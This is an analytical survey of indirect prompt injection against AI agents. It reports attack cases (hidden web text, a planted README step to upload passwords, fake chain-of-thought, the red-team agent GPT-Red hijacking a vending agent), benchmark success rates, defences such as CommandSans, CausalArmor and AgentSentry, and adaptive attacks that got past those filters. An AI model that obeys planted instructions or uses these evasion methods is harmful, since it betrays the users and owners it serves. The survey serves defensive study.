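Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser, and instructions on the page influenced it even when the user couldn't see them. The paper also describes attacks through emails, imported code, and text that a user copies from a website into a chatbot. A short planted instruction can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

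Hidden text reaches the model because software that extracts text from a page usually ignores how the page looks. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, including one to tell the user that the £52 subscription was free. The extractor dropped two of the instructions, one in an HTML comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, although a human visitor could have seen only one of them.

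### How it differs from a jailbreak

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts "designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance." The user normally writes a jailbreak to get something that the model's developer forbids. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the action may be one that the agent performs every day, such as issuing a refund. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much here, since a refund isn't dangerous in itself and is wrong only because the owner didn't want it.

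In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the instructions of the business that runs the agent, for example by persuading a shop's chatbot to grant a discount that the owner has ruled out. The harness can at least put the owner's instructions and the customer's message under different role tags, but in an indirect attack, the hostile sentence often sits in the middle of a tool result that is otherwise genuine and useful.

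### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in databases for almost thirty years. Suppose the shop's website looks up orders by pasting a customer's surname into a command in SQL, the language of most databases:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Okafor'`

In an SQL injection, someone types text such as `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a surname, which makes the query's condition true for every row, so the database returns every customer's orders. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the customer's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

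In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C argues that language models lack the remedy available for SQL injection. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark passages as data or train the model to give some passages more weight, but David C regards these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself doesn't make.

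David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage a deceived model can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

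He also compares the problem to SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had protected them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of data leaks. He warns that companies are now at a similar stage as they add language models to most kinds of software.

### Is the weakness inherent?

The case for calling the weakness inherent has three premises:

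1. The model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens.
2. Developers train it to follow instructions that appear in this sequence.
3. Outsiders write part of the sequence.

An outsider can put an instruction in external content, and the model may follow it. The usual reply is that developers can train a model to recognise whose instructions count.

A model can learn not to follow instructions in external content, even though it reads that content and the user's instructions as a single sequence. A bank clerk also reads a letter as one sequence of words, and she won't empty the safe because the letter tells her to. But training can't guarantee safety for every possible input, as a parameterised query does, because a model learns from examples and may fail on text that differs from them. Ye and colleagues also found that models tend to judge a passage's origin by how it sounds, so an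 attacker can imitate the style of a trusted source.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that a technique called Fake Chain-of-Thought succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The name suggests planted text that resembles the model's own reasoning. The newer model still read everything as one sequence, so it had evidently learned in training to tell the sources of text apart better, though not perfectly.

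Of the argument's premises, the second depends most directly on training. Developers now teach models to rank the system prompt above the user, and the user above text from tools. If a model ignored every instruction in a tool result, the second premise would be false. But users often want an agent to act on instructions in a file or an email, so a useful model has to follow some of them and judge which ones.

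The third premise depends on the product. An agent that reads only its owner's notes has little exposure to outsiders, whereas an agent that answers customers has to read what they write. Training can't change this, but the designer can by restricting what the agent reads or what it may do afterwards.

The argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that training alone can't rule out a successful injection. David C is also cautious, writing that such attacks may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Measuring how often they succeed requires tests.

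### When the user wants the instructions followed

A programmer downloads a project and asks her agent to set it up by following the README, the file that explains how to install it. The README lists two packages to install and a script to run, and the agent has to follow these instructions to do what she asked. If the README also includes an instruction to upload a file of passwords "for diagnostics", the agent should leave that step out. That instruction has the same author, file and grammatical form as the others, so the agent has to judge whether each step belongs to setting up the project and whether the programmer would approve of it. Even this check fails if the script itself is malicious, because running it looks like a normal part of the installation.

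An agent that handles email has to decide which instructions in the messages to follow. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to deal with customers' messages. If a customer writes "please send me my invoice," the owner wants the agent to send it. If the same customer asks for everyone's invoices, the agent should decline. The owner has allowed customers to make certain kinds of request, but has probably never written down which ones. Training can teach a model what shop owners generally want, but not that this owner lets only her accountant ask for everyone's invoices.

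Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested a milder case. He prepared an algebra quiz as a PDF with five problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical on the page, but its extractable text also contained a sixth problem, to solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0. The hidden text also included more conspicuous requests: one for an AI solver to identify its provider and version, one for a cryptographic signature, and one borrowed from *The Shining*.

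Howard gave each version to Claude and Codex in a new session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants ignored the signing request and the film reference, and neither stated its identity. Codex wrote, "Embedded AI-directed notes are treated as document content, not instructions." Both also noticed that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page but still solved it, correctly giving 3 and 8.

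It is debatable whether this was a failure. The user had asked for a complete answer sheet, the extra work was harmless, and both assistants mentioned that the problem was hidden. A teacher who read their notes could delete the answer. Howard is concerned that an outsider was able to enlarge the task. His experiment ran each model only once per version, so it can't establish how often this happens, but it does suggest how an attacker might proceed. The assistants rejected text that was plainly addressed to an AI and accepted text that looked like part of the work. A step planted in a README would therefore be more likely to work if it looked like an installation step than if it looked like a command to ignore the user.

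### How developers train resistance

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. From TechRepublic's account, the process works roughly as follows:

1. GPT-Red writes an attack, for example an instruction for a tool result that the model under training will read.
2. The model, here called the defender, attempts its task with the attack in its context.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender violates an instruction of higher priority.
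4. OpenAI uses the successful attacks to train the defender, and GPT-Red then has to find new ones.

GPT-Red has also worked against an agent in real use called Vendy, which runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got Vendy to cut its prices and to ask only 50 cents for something worth over $100. It also made Vendy cancel an order that a different customer had placed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's GPT-Red tests, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%, which suggests that training does more than hide the problem. But the training was also based on GPT-Red, so Astra may be better prepared for this test than for attackers who use other methods.

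According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injection attacks. The same model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

Developers can also overdo this training. A model that ignored every instruction in external content would score 100% on such a test but could not follow a README. OpenAI says its training aims to preserve the ability to complete legitimate tasks, and a resistance score is meaningful only if the model has kept that ability.

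### Attacks outside the laboratory

People have begun to use hidden instructions in ordinary disputes. *prompt injection*, Masnick and Moody's collection of posts on the website Techdirt, includes an August 2026 report on a litigant without a lawyer who hid instructions in court filings, then hid more after the other participants in the case found out. Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, had warned a year earlier that one party could influence a court's summarising tool this way without the judge seeing anything. Lawyers have since tested this and found that some models report the hidden text and others don't.

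TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) describes how Jason Gibson, a historian at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, used the same trick to catch cheating by hiding an instruction in an exam question. *시험지에 '이 방법'으로 함정 숨겨놨더니⋯AI 쓴 학생 줄줄이 적발* (설, 2026) reports that the question was about the Industrial Revolution and that the instruction, in white text on a white background, was to include the word "Madagascar" in the answer. The word appeared in 32 of 35 answers. Gibson later corrected the mark of one student who appealed.

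The exam results are weaker evidence about agents than they appear. The students had apparently pasted the question into a chatbot, so the hidden sentence reached the model in the user's message. Nothing showed the model that someone else had written it, and following a harmless request from a user is normally correct. An agent that fetched the exam page itself would receive the sentence as a tool result and have more reason to ignore it.

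EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), found in 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely sold assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. Cross notes that it allowed an attacker to extract data through indirect injection without any action by the user. Two years earlier, Greshake and colleagues had described the general pattern, in which an assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it out. Companies train their staff to be careful with links and attachments because many attacks on office workers depend on someone opening them, but that training doesn't protect against instructions that the assistant reads on its own.

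These cases show that the method works on real systems and that people without special skills can try it, but not how often agents encounter planted instructions or how often the instructions succeed.

### One model, many rates

Published attack success rates for a single model can vary widely. The table lists results for GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, TechRepublic, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which also covers rival models.

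| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Known attacks through connected services (ChatGPT version of August) | 0.0% |
| Direct attacks by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan benchmark as run for Anthropic's card, one attempt | 3.1% |
| The same benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Larger Gray Swan benchmark in OpenAI's card, up to 15 attempts | 27.0% |
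| Planted messages on a simulated message board | 52% |

OpenAI has dropped the test in the first row because recent models resist nearly every attack in it. The last row comes from a test that OpenAI repeatedly revised to provoke bad behaviour. In that test, an agent with a browsing task could find a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in about half the runs. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

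The ranking of models depends on the test. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna 2.94% of the time, slightly less often than against Sol. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Luna did far worse than Sol, and an attacker succeeded against it within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, built the benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. Participants in a competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or an unintended payment. The version in Anthropic's card contains 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on several models.

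Claude Opus 5 did best in Anthropic's comparison. A single attack attempt succeeded against it 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The success rates against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. The best model from another company was Muse Spark, with a success rate of 16.5% for attackers given 15 attempts.

OpenAI's card reports a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, but on a larger set of 1,810 attacks. That set was probably harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% on it and 20.0% on the smaller set. A rough conversion using the same proportion would put Astra at about 6% on the smaller set, still well above 2.0%. The comparison favours Astra in one respect, because OpenAI tested it with safeguards on and Anthropic tested Claude without additional ones.

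*FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, describes a benchmark of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them. If the claim is right, other benchmarks would give Carbon a misleading perfect score.

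### Surfaces and safeguards

Anthropic also measured how success rates vary with the type of task, testing Opus 5 in programming environments, in computer use (where the model operates a graphical interface) and in a web browser. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded when the models could think before acting. The number in brackets is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

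| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

For programming and computer use, the safeguards were probes that inspect each tool result for planted instructions. The browser scenarios used Anthropic's "auto mode", which combines these probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The zero in the last cell therefore reflects the model and both defences together. Without them, Opus 5 failed in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios, or in 15 when it acted without thinking first.

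The table doesn't cover the level of protection that many users will have. Claude Cowork, where Anthropic ran the browser test, always uses the probes, but auto mode is optional. Users who leave auto mode off have more protection than the model alone provides, but less than the configuration that scored zero.

A model's resistance to hidden instructions on one surface is a poor guide to its resistance on another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in programming but 29.7% in the browser. For Opus 4.8, thinking before acting reduced the success rate in programming from 17.44% to 7.03%, but the rate in the browser was 17.8% without thinking and 31.5% with it. Part of the difference between surfaces arises because professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, wrote the browser attacks, while an automated tool produced the others.

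The programming figures may also be too favourable to Opus 5. Gray Swan's tool had been tuned on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models, before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. An attacker who had practised on Opus 5 itself might have found more weaknesses. In the computer-use tests, the tool did adapt directly to the test cases.

If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all such situations, zero failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic chose these scenarios so that the model would always see the attack, which makes them harder than ordinary browsing, but a new kind of attack could succeed in all of them.

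### What fifteen attempts add

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, p, is 0.002, so the formula predicts a 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts. Anthropic measured 2.0%. The formula also overestimates the success rate for other models.

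| Model | One attempt, measured | Fifteen attempts, by the formula | Fifteen attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding explains some of the gap for Opus 5, since 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. But even 0.15% would give 2.2%, and rounding can't explain the much larger gap for GPT-5.6 Sol.

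The more likely reason is that the chance of success differs between scenarios. OpenAI describes the benchmark's rates as averages across the different harmful behaviours. Suppose Opus 5 were completely safe in 27 of the 28 scenarios, and each attempt in the remaining one had a 5.6% chance of success. The average for one attempt would be 5.6% ÷ 28 = 0.2%, which matches the measured rate. Within 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed in the weak scenario 58% of the time, making the average 58% ÷ 28, or about 2.1%, close to the measured 2.0%. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but it must be somewhat uneven in this way to produce the published figures.

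Successes in Anthropic's computer-use test were similarly uneven across scenarios. The 0.54% rate came from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, and all 15 were in one scenario that was attempted 200 times. The success rate in that scenario was 7.5% per attempt, so an attacker with 15 independent attempts would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. In the browser test, the successes against Opus 5 without safeguards were concentrated in 11 scenarios, where more than 40% of attempts succeeded.

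The risk from a persistent attacker therefore varies between users, even though it averages 2.0%. Most are probably much safer than that, but a few, whose tasks resemble a weak scenario, are in considerable danger. Users can't easily tell which group they are in.

### Nearly solved, or open to persistence

There is good evidence for optimism. In programming, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about a twelfth as often as attacks on its predecessor, and GPT-6 Astra's 15-attempt attack success rate was less than a third of its predecessor's. Developers have retired several older benchmarks because their models hardly ever fail them. Anthropic also points out that its tests favor the attacker, since a real attacker seldom knows exactly how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic has since released newer models, most recently those announced in *Introducing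 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The pessimistic reading is that even a low success rate is dangerous, because an attacker can make many attempts. They can buy access to the same model and practise without the victim being able to detect it, although this won't reveal how the victim's harness works. They can also plant one text where many agents will read it, without knowing in advance which ones are vulnerable. If 100,000 agents read a web page and the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, it hijacks about 200 of them.

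Which reading is more useful depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do. A shop owner can reasonably let Opus 5 sort delivery comments, because the worst result is a parcel with the wrong label. Letting the agent issue refunds without approval is riskier, because a fraudster can place fifteen orders in an afternoon, each with a differently worded comment, and needs only one of them to work.

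## Cleaning external content before the model reads it

A harness can clean a tool result before adding it to the context, so that the model never reads instructions planted in it. Suppose the shop's owner asks her agent to find out what a courier charges for a 12 kg parcel and email the price to a customer. The courier's web page gives the right price, but an attacker has added hidden text and two reviews to the page. The table lists five ways to treat the page and what each would do if it worked perfectly.

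| Passage on the page | Extract visible text | Mark as data | Classify the page | Remove instructions to AI | Parse out the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price table: 12 kg costs €14 | Kept | Kept | Blocked | Kept | Kept |
| "Stick the label on the longest side" | Kept | Kept | Blocked | Kept | Dropped |
| Invisible order to AI assistants to send out the customer list | Dropped | Kept | Blocked | Dropped | Dropped |
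| Review that tells AI assistants to refund an order first | Kept | Kept | Blocked | Dropped | Dropped |
| Review that falsely puts the price for 12 kg at €41 | Kept | Kept | Blocked | Kept | May replace the true price |

The harness can render the page as a browser does and discard any text a person wouldn't see because it is invisible, tiny or off the screen. On Saxton's fake council page, this would have removed five of the six planted instructions. It would also discard image descriptions written for blind visitors, which an agent can often use. The main weakness is that an attacker can put the instruction in visible text, such as a review, and nobody will notice if only the agent reads the page.

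### AgentDojo

Most tests of the other four approaches use AgentDojo, a simulated workplace (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel booking, office work and the messaging service Slack. It pairs each task with several possible attacker goals, such as sending money to another account, and plants a matching instruction in a tool result the agent will read. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the current version, which has 949 such pairs. The most common attack is a note, disguised as an important message from the user, that asks the agent to do something else first.

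Researchers usually report the attack success rate together with the share of tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack.

### Marking text as data

Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for instance with special tokens, to help the model distinguish it from instructions (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). The technique's inventors reported that it reduced attack success from more than 50% to less than 2%, according to *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025).

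Later tests on AgentDojo found much smaller effects. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured a drop in attack success rate from 57.7% to 41.7% for GPT-4o, but the share of tasks it completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.0% to 71.7%. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, found an average drop in attack success from 30.5% to 28.3% across three smaller models. In Zhang and colleagues' test, delimiters raised the standard attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 33.2% to 48.6%.

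These tests mostly used the simplest form of spotlighting, plain delimiters around the untrusted text. Forms that alter the text throughout may work better, but as with role tags, marking the text works only if the model acts on the marks correctly.

### Classifying text, and false alarms

A classifier labels each tool result as safe or unsafe, and the harness withholds the unsafe ones. This can stop nearly all attacks, but the agent may also complete far fewer tasks. One detector that Das and colleagues tested reduced attack success against GPT-4o from 34.7% to zero. With no attack present, it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 69.1% to 7.2%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a different detector, which reduced attack success from 57.7% to 8.0% and task completion from 83.0% to 41.5%.

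Even a far more accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms if poisoned pages are rare. Suppose that one page in 10,000 is poisoned, and that the classifier detects 99% of poisoned pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. For every 10,000 pages, the expected numbers are:

- true alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99

That makes about 100 false alarms for each true one, so a flagged page has less than a 1% chance of being poisoned. To bring the ratio down to one to one, the classifier would have to flag no more than about one clean page in 10,000. AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks, is far too small to show whether a classifier's false-alarm rate is that low.

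The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one page in 100 were poisoned, as might happen in an inbox under attack, the same classifier would produce equal numbers of true and false alarms. In ordinary browsing, though, a person who had to check 100 harmless pages for each poisoned one would soon stop looking closely. What the harness does after an alarm therefore matters, because deleting one sentence from a clean page usually does less harm than blocking the page.

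### CommandSans

CommandSans removes individual passages and doesn't try to judge whether an instruction is malicious. It removes every instruction addressed to an AI, on the principle that data shouldn't contain any. It works as follows:

1. The harness passes each tool result to a small language model, which splits it into tokens.
2. The model labels each token as part of an instruction to an AI or not.
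3. The harness deletes the labelled tokens and adds the rest to the agent's context.

Das and colleagues trained the labelling model on 4,000 harmless samples from two existing collections. GPT-4 had marked the instructions to AI systems in these samples and left instructions to people unmarked, so the advice about the parcel label should survive. The labelling model has only 279 million parameters and can't follow instructions, including an attacker's. For a second version, the team added 5,431 artificial tool results with planted attacks.

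On AgentDojo, the second version reduced attack success from 34.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4o and from 16.0% to 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 69.1% of tasks without the filter and 77.3% with it, a gain that is probably due to chance. Gemini's completion rate fell from 79.4% to 74.2%.

On another benchmark, BIPIA, the filter reduced attack success overall, but the rate for questions about code barely fell, from 35.5% to 35.0%. The filter had removed the instructions but left the malicious code beside them. The second version did worse than the first on this benchmark, with an overall rate of 26.5% against 13.8%, so training on artificial attacks didn't help against every kind of attack.

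*PARSE* (2026) hypothesizes that the filter might also delete harmless legal or financial wording, such as "shall" in a contract. A more certain problem is that many software projects include a file of directions for coding agents, which a harness using CommandSans would have to exempt from filtering.

### Rewriting the page

Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a full language model as the cleaner. Their defence has two parts, which they call firewalls. The Minimizer checks each outgoing tool call and removes private information that the task doesn't need. If the agent included the customer's name in its search for courier prices, the Minimizer should take it out. The Sanitizer receives the user's request and the tool result, and rewrites the result without any suspected instructions. The agent receives only the rewritten version.

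On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer by itself reduced attack success from 57.7% to zero. It lowered the agent's task completion rate from 83.0% to 74.1% when there was no attack, but raised it from 50.0% to 69.2% under attack because attacks no longer diverted the agent. Adding the Minimizer did not improve security further in this test, and it lowered the completion rate without an attack to 58.4% because it often removed details the task needed.

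### Extracting only the needed fields

The agent needs only one number from the courier's page, and a number has no room for an instruction. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, built a defence on this idea:

1. When the agent decides to call a tool, a language model states what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. For the courier, this might be a price in euros between 1 and 200.
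2. After the tool returns the page, the model extracts only the data that fits this description.
3. Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need a long passage of text. For these, a second module called CheckTool shows the passage to the model and observes whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the words that triggered the call.

On AgentDojo, the combination cut the success rate of the standard attack from 26.5% to 0.5% for gpt-oss-120b and from 29.8% to 0.1% for Qwen3-32B. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack, from 61.9% to 48.5% for gpt-oss-120b and from 83.5% to 45.4% for Qwen3-32B.

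Much of the loss came from CheckTool, which sometimes misclassified normal data as a trigger and deleted it. When only the extraction step was used and it was given the whole conversation, Qwen3-32B completed 72.2% of tasks. Attack success, averaged over three attacks and a run without one, was 0.7%, compared with 10.3% for the undefended agent. This looks like a better trade-off for most purposes, although the same change made Llama 3.1 70B worse at its tasks.

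### Testing what drives the next action

All these methods clean every tool result, and each unnecessary cleaning can remove something useful. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, proposed to clean only when untrusted text appears to be driving a risky action, such as sending a message or making a payment. For an action Y, a context C and a part X of that context, they define the influence of X as

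Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

where P is the probability that a model would choose Y. If removing a part makes the action much less likely, that part has a large influence.

Suppose the agent has read the courier's page and proposes to refund an order. The model gives this action a probability of 0.5 with the full context, 0.4 without the owner's request and 0.0005 without the page. In natural logarithms, the request has an influence of about 0.2 and the page 6.9. The page dominates, so CausalArmor intervenes. If the agent instead proposes to email the price to the customer, the probabilities might be 0.5 with the full context, 0.0005 without the request and 0.05 without the page, since the model would have to guess the price. The request then has an influence of 6.9 and the page 2.3, so CausalArmor lets the email go out.

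Commercial services usually don't reveal these probabilities, so CausalArmor calculates them with a smaller open model. When it finds that a tool result dominates, another model cleans that result. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent has written since reading it, because that reasoning may already include the planted instruction as part of the job. The agent then chooses its action again. Without the blanking, average attack success rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

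In Kim and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the standard attack's success rate fell from 32.5% to 0.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 5.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's completion rate on tasks without an attack also fell, from 92.8% to 86.6%, and it took 22% longer.

Zhang and colleagues got much worse results when they tested CausalArmor as a rival to their own method. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on each of three models, and CausalArmor intervened in 45–66% of ordinary tasks. The two teams used different agent models and partly different attacks, so either set of results could be right for its own setting. CausalArmor will inevitably raise some false alarms, because a user may ask the agent to follow the instructions in a letter, and the letter should then determine the next action. With GPT-4o, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 78.4% to 71.1%, even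 though CausalArmor intervened in more than half of them. This shows that a false alarm can be fairly harmless if the response is mild.

AgentSentry, Zhang and colleagues' own method, compares actions instead of probabilities. After each tool result, it holds the agent's next action and reruns the model several times without executing anything:

1. It replaces the user's request with a fixed question that asks whether the retrieved content is trying to control the agent. If so, the model quotes the passage and names the action it calls for.
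2. It deletes the quoted passage from a copy of the content.
3. It runs the model again with the cleaned copy, once with the user's request and once with the fixed question.
4. If the agent's proposed action disappears after the cleaning even though the user's request is still there, and the action named in reply to the fixed question disappears too, AgentSentry concludes that the content was in control. The agent continues from the cleaned copy.

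In the courier example, removing the review's instruction would eliminate the refund but not the email to the customer. AgentSentry also compares results over three successive tool calls to catch instructions that take effect later.

With AgentSentry, the attack success rate on AgentDojo, averaged over three kinds of attack, fell from 26.2% to zero for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for Qwen3-Max. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 78.4% to 76.3% for GPT-4o and from 85.6% to 80.4% for Qwen3-Max. AgentSentry intervened in 2–5% of ordinary tasks. Those tasks took about 2.2 times as long and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

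On 560 attacked office tasks, the full system, which continued working after an alarm, completed 92.3%, compared with 55.4% for a version that made the same diagnosis but stopped at each alarm.

AgentSentry did less well in longer tasks, where the planted text took effect only after several steps or came in pieces. Attackers succeeded in 11 of 96 such cases.

### SPILLWAY

SPILLWAY relies mostly on fixed rules and makes few extra calls to a model. Its sanitiser deletes forged role markers, passages that give the agent orders, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed, and it keeps a record of the deleted text. A separate check then examines the destination of each action, such as the recipient of an email. A destination must generally come from the user's request or from a field that the tool itself filled in, such as the sender of an email, and not from the body of a message. If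 the check refuses an action, a language model can sometimes overrule it, but not when the destination appears in the deleted text.

With the defense, the average attack success rate across three small models and all four parts of AgentDojo fell from 30.5% to zero. The share of tasks the agents completed fell from 54.0% to 52.2% when there was no attack, and rose from 41.7% to 47.4% under attack.

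The zero attack success rate is mainly evidence for the destination check, which is a restriction on what an agent may do. In tests on one of the models, that check stopped every attack without the sanitiser. The sanitiser helped the agent stay on its task, raising the completion rate under attack by about ten percentage points on both the Slack and the travel tasks. One of its rules looks for the exact markers that AgentDojo's standard attack uses, so the sanitiser's success against that attack is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one.

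### Why the scores flatter the defences

The table gives results on AgentDojo for all six methods, as percentages before and after adding the defence.

| Method and agent model | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommandSans, second version, GPT-4o | 34.7 → 3.5 | 69.1 → 77.3 | 46.9 → 63.8 |
| Sanitizer firewall, GPT-4o | 57.7 → 0.0 | 83.0 → 74.1 | 50.0 → 69.2 |
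| Tool Result Parsing with CheckTool, Qwen3-32B | 29.8 → 0.1 | 83.5 → 45.4 | 66.0 → 47.4 |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1 → 0.1 | 92.8 → 86.6 | 90.4 → 87.1 |
| AgentSentry, GPT-4o | 26.2 → 0.0 | 78.4 → 76.3 | 50.4 → 74.1 |
| SPILLWAY, average of three small models | 30.5 → 0.0 | 54.0 → 52.2 | 41.7 → 47.4 |

These rows can't serve as a ranking. Undefended GPT-4o appears three times, with attack success rates from 26.2% to 57.7%, because the teams used different attacks and versions of the benchmark.

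Bhagwatkar and colleagues took their own perfect score as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. Most of the benchmarks' attacks follow a few rigid templates, so a filter that recognises those templates can look excellent. Another benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure useful work, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score.

Other faults in the benchmarks also distort the scores. In a few AgentDojo tasks, the planted text overwrites information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent cannot complete the task under any defence. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired these tasks and some overly strict scoring rules, undefended GPT-4o completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%. A third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection. Attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3% when the agent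 could choose its own tools, so the forced selection accounted for most of the successful attacks.

The standard attacks also rarely work on newer models. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, ran AgentDojo's 935 planted instructions against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, and only 0.2% succeeded. The model's training already made it resist nearly all of these attacks, so adding a filter could reduce the success rate very little in this test.

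### Attacks adjusted to the defence

An attacker can study a published filter and revise an attack until it gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with such adaptive attacks and reported that most of them failed. Developers of several of the methods above have since run similar tests, but on their own methods.

The Sanitizer firewall did much worse. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked it on AgentDojo's Slack tasks in three stages, moving to the next stage only when an attack had failed. The standard attack never succeeded. Planted text that looked like harmless technical information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. In the last stage, a language model that knew about the defence used feedback to revise its attack up to ten times, which raised the total success rate to 30.0%. An older filter that also relied on a language model let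 through 75.5% of attacks in the same test.

Human experts attacked CommandSans with access to its source code, and they could see which parts of their message it deleted. Their attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time without the filter and 2.8% with it. Most of the successful attacks used unusual punctuation inside words, and Das and colleagues retrained the model to handle that. One attacker got through by presenting the instruction as a compliance rule, which is harder to fix because real emails and documents are full of such rules.

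Zhang and colleagues designed 36 attacks to target AgentSentry's weak points. Nineteen of them worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. With so few cases, the true share of attacks that work on an undefended agent and also get past AgentSentry could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%.

CausalArmor's hardest test used an attacker that read the conversation and rewrote the shop's product catalogue to suit it. CausalArmor reduced attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%. However, Kim and colleagues don't report giving the attacker any knowledge of CausalArmor, and they acknowledge that someone who knew which small model calculates the probabilities could practise against that model.

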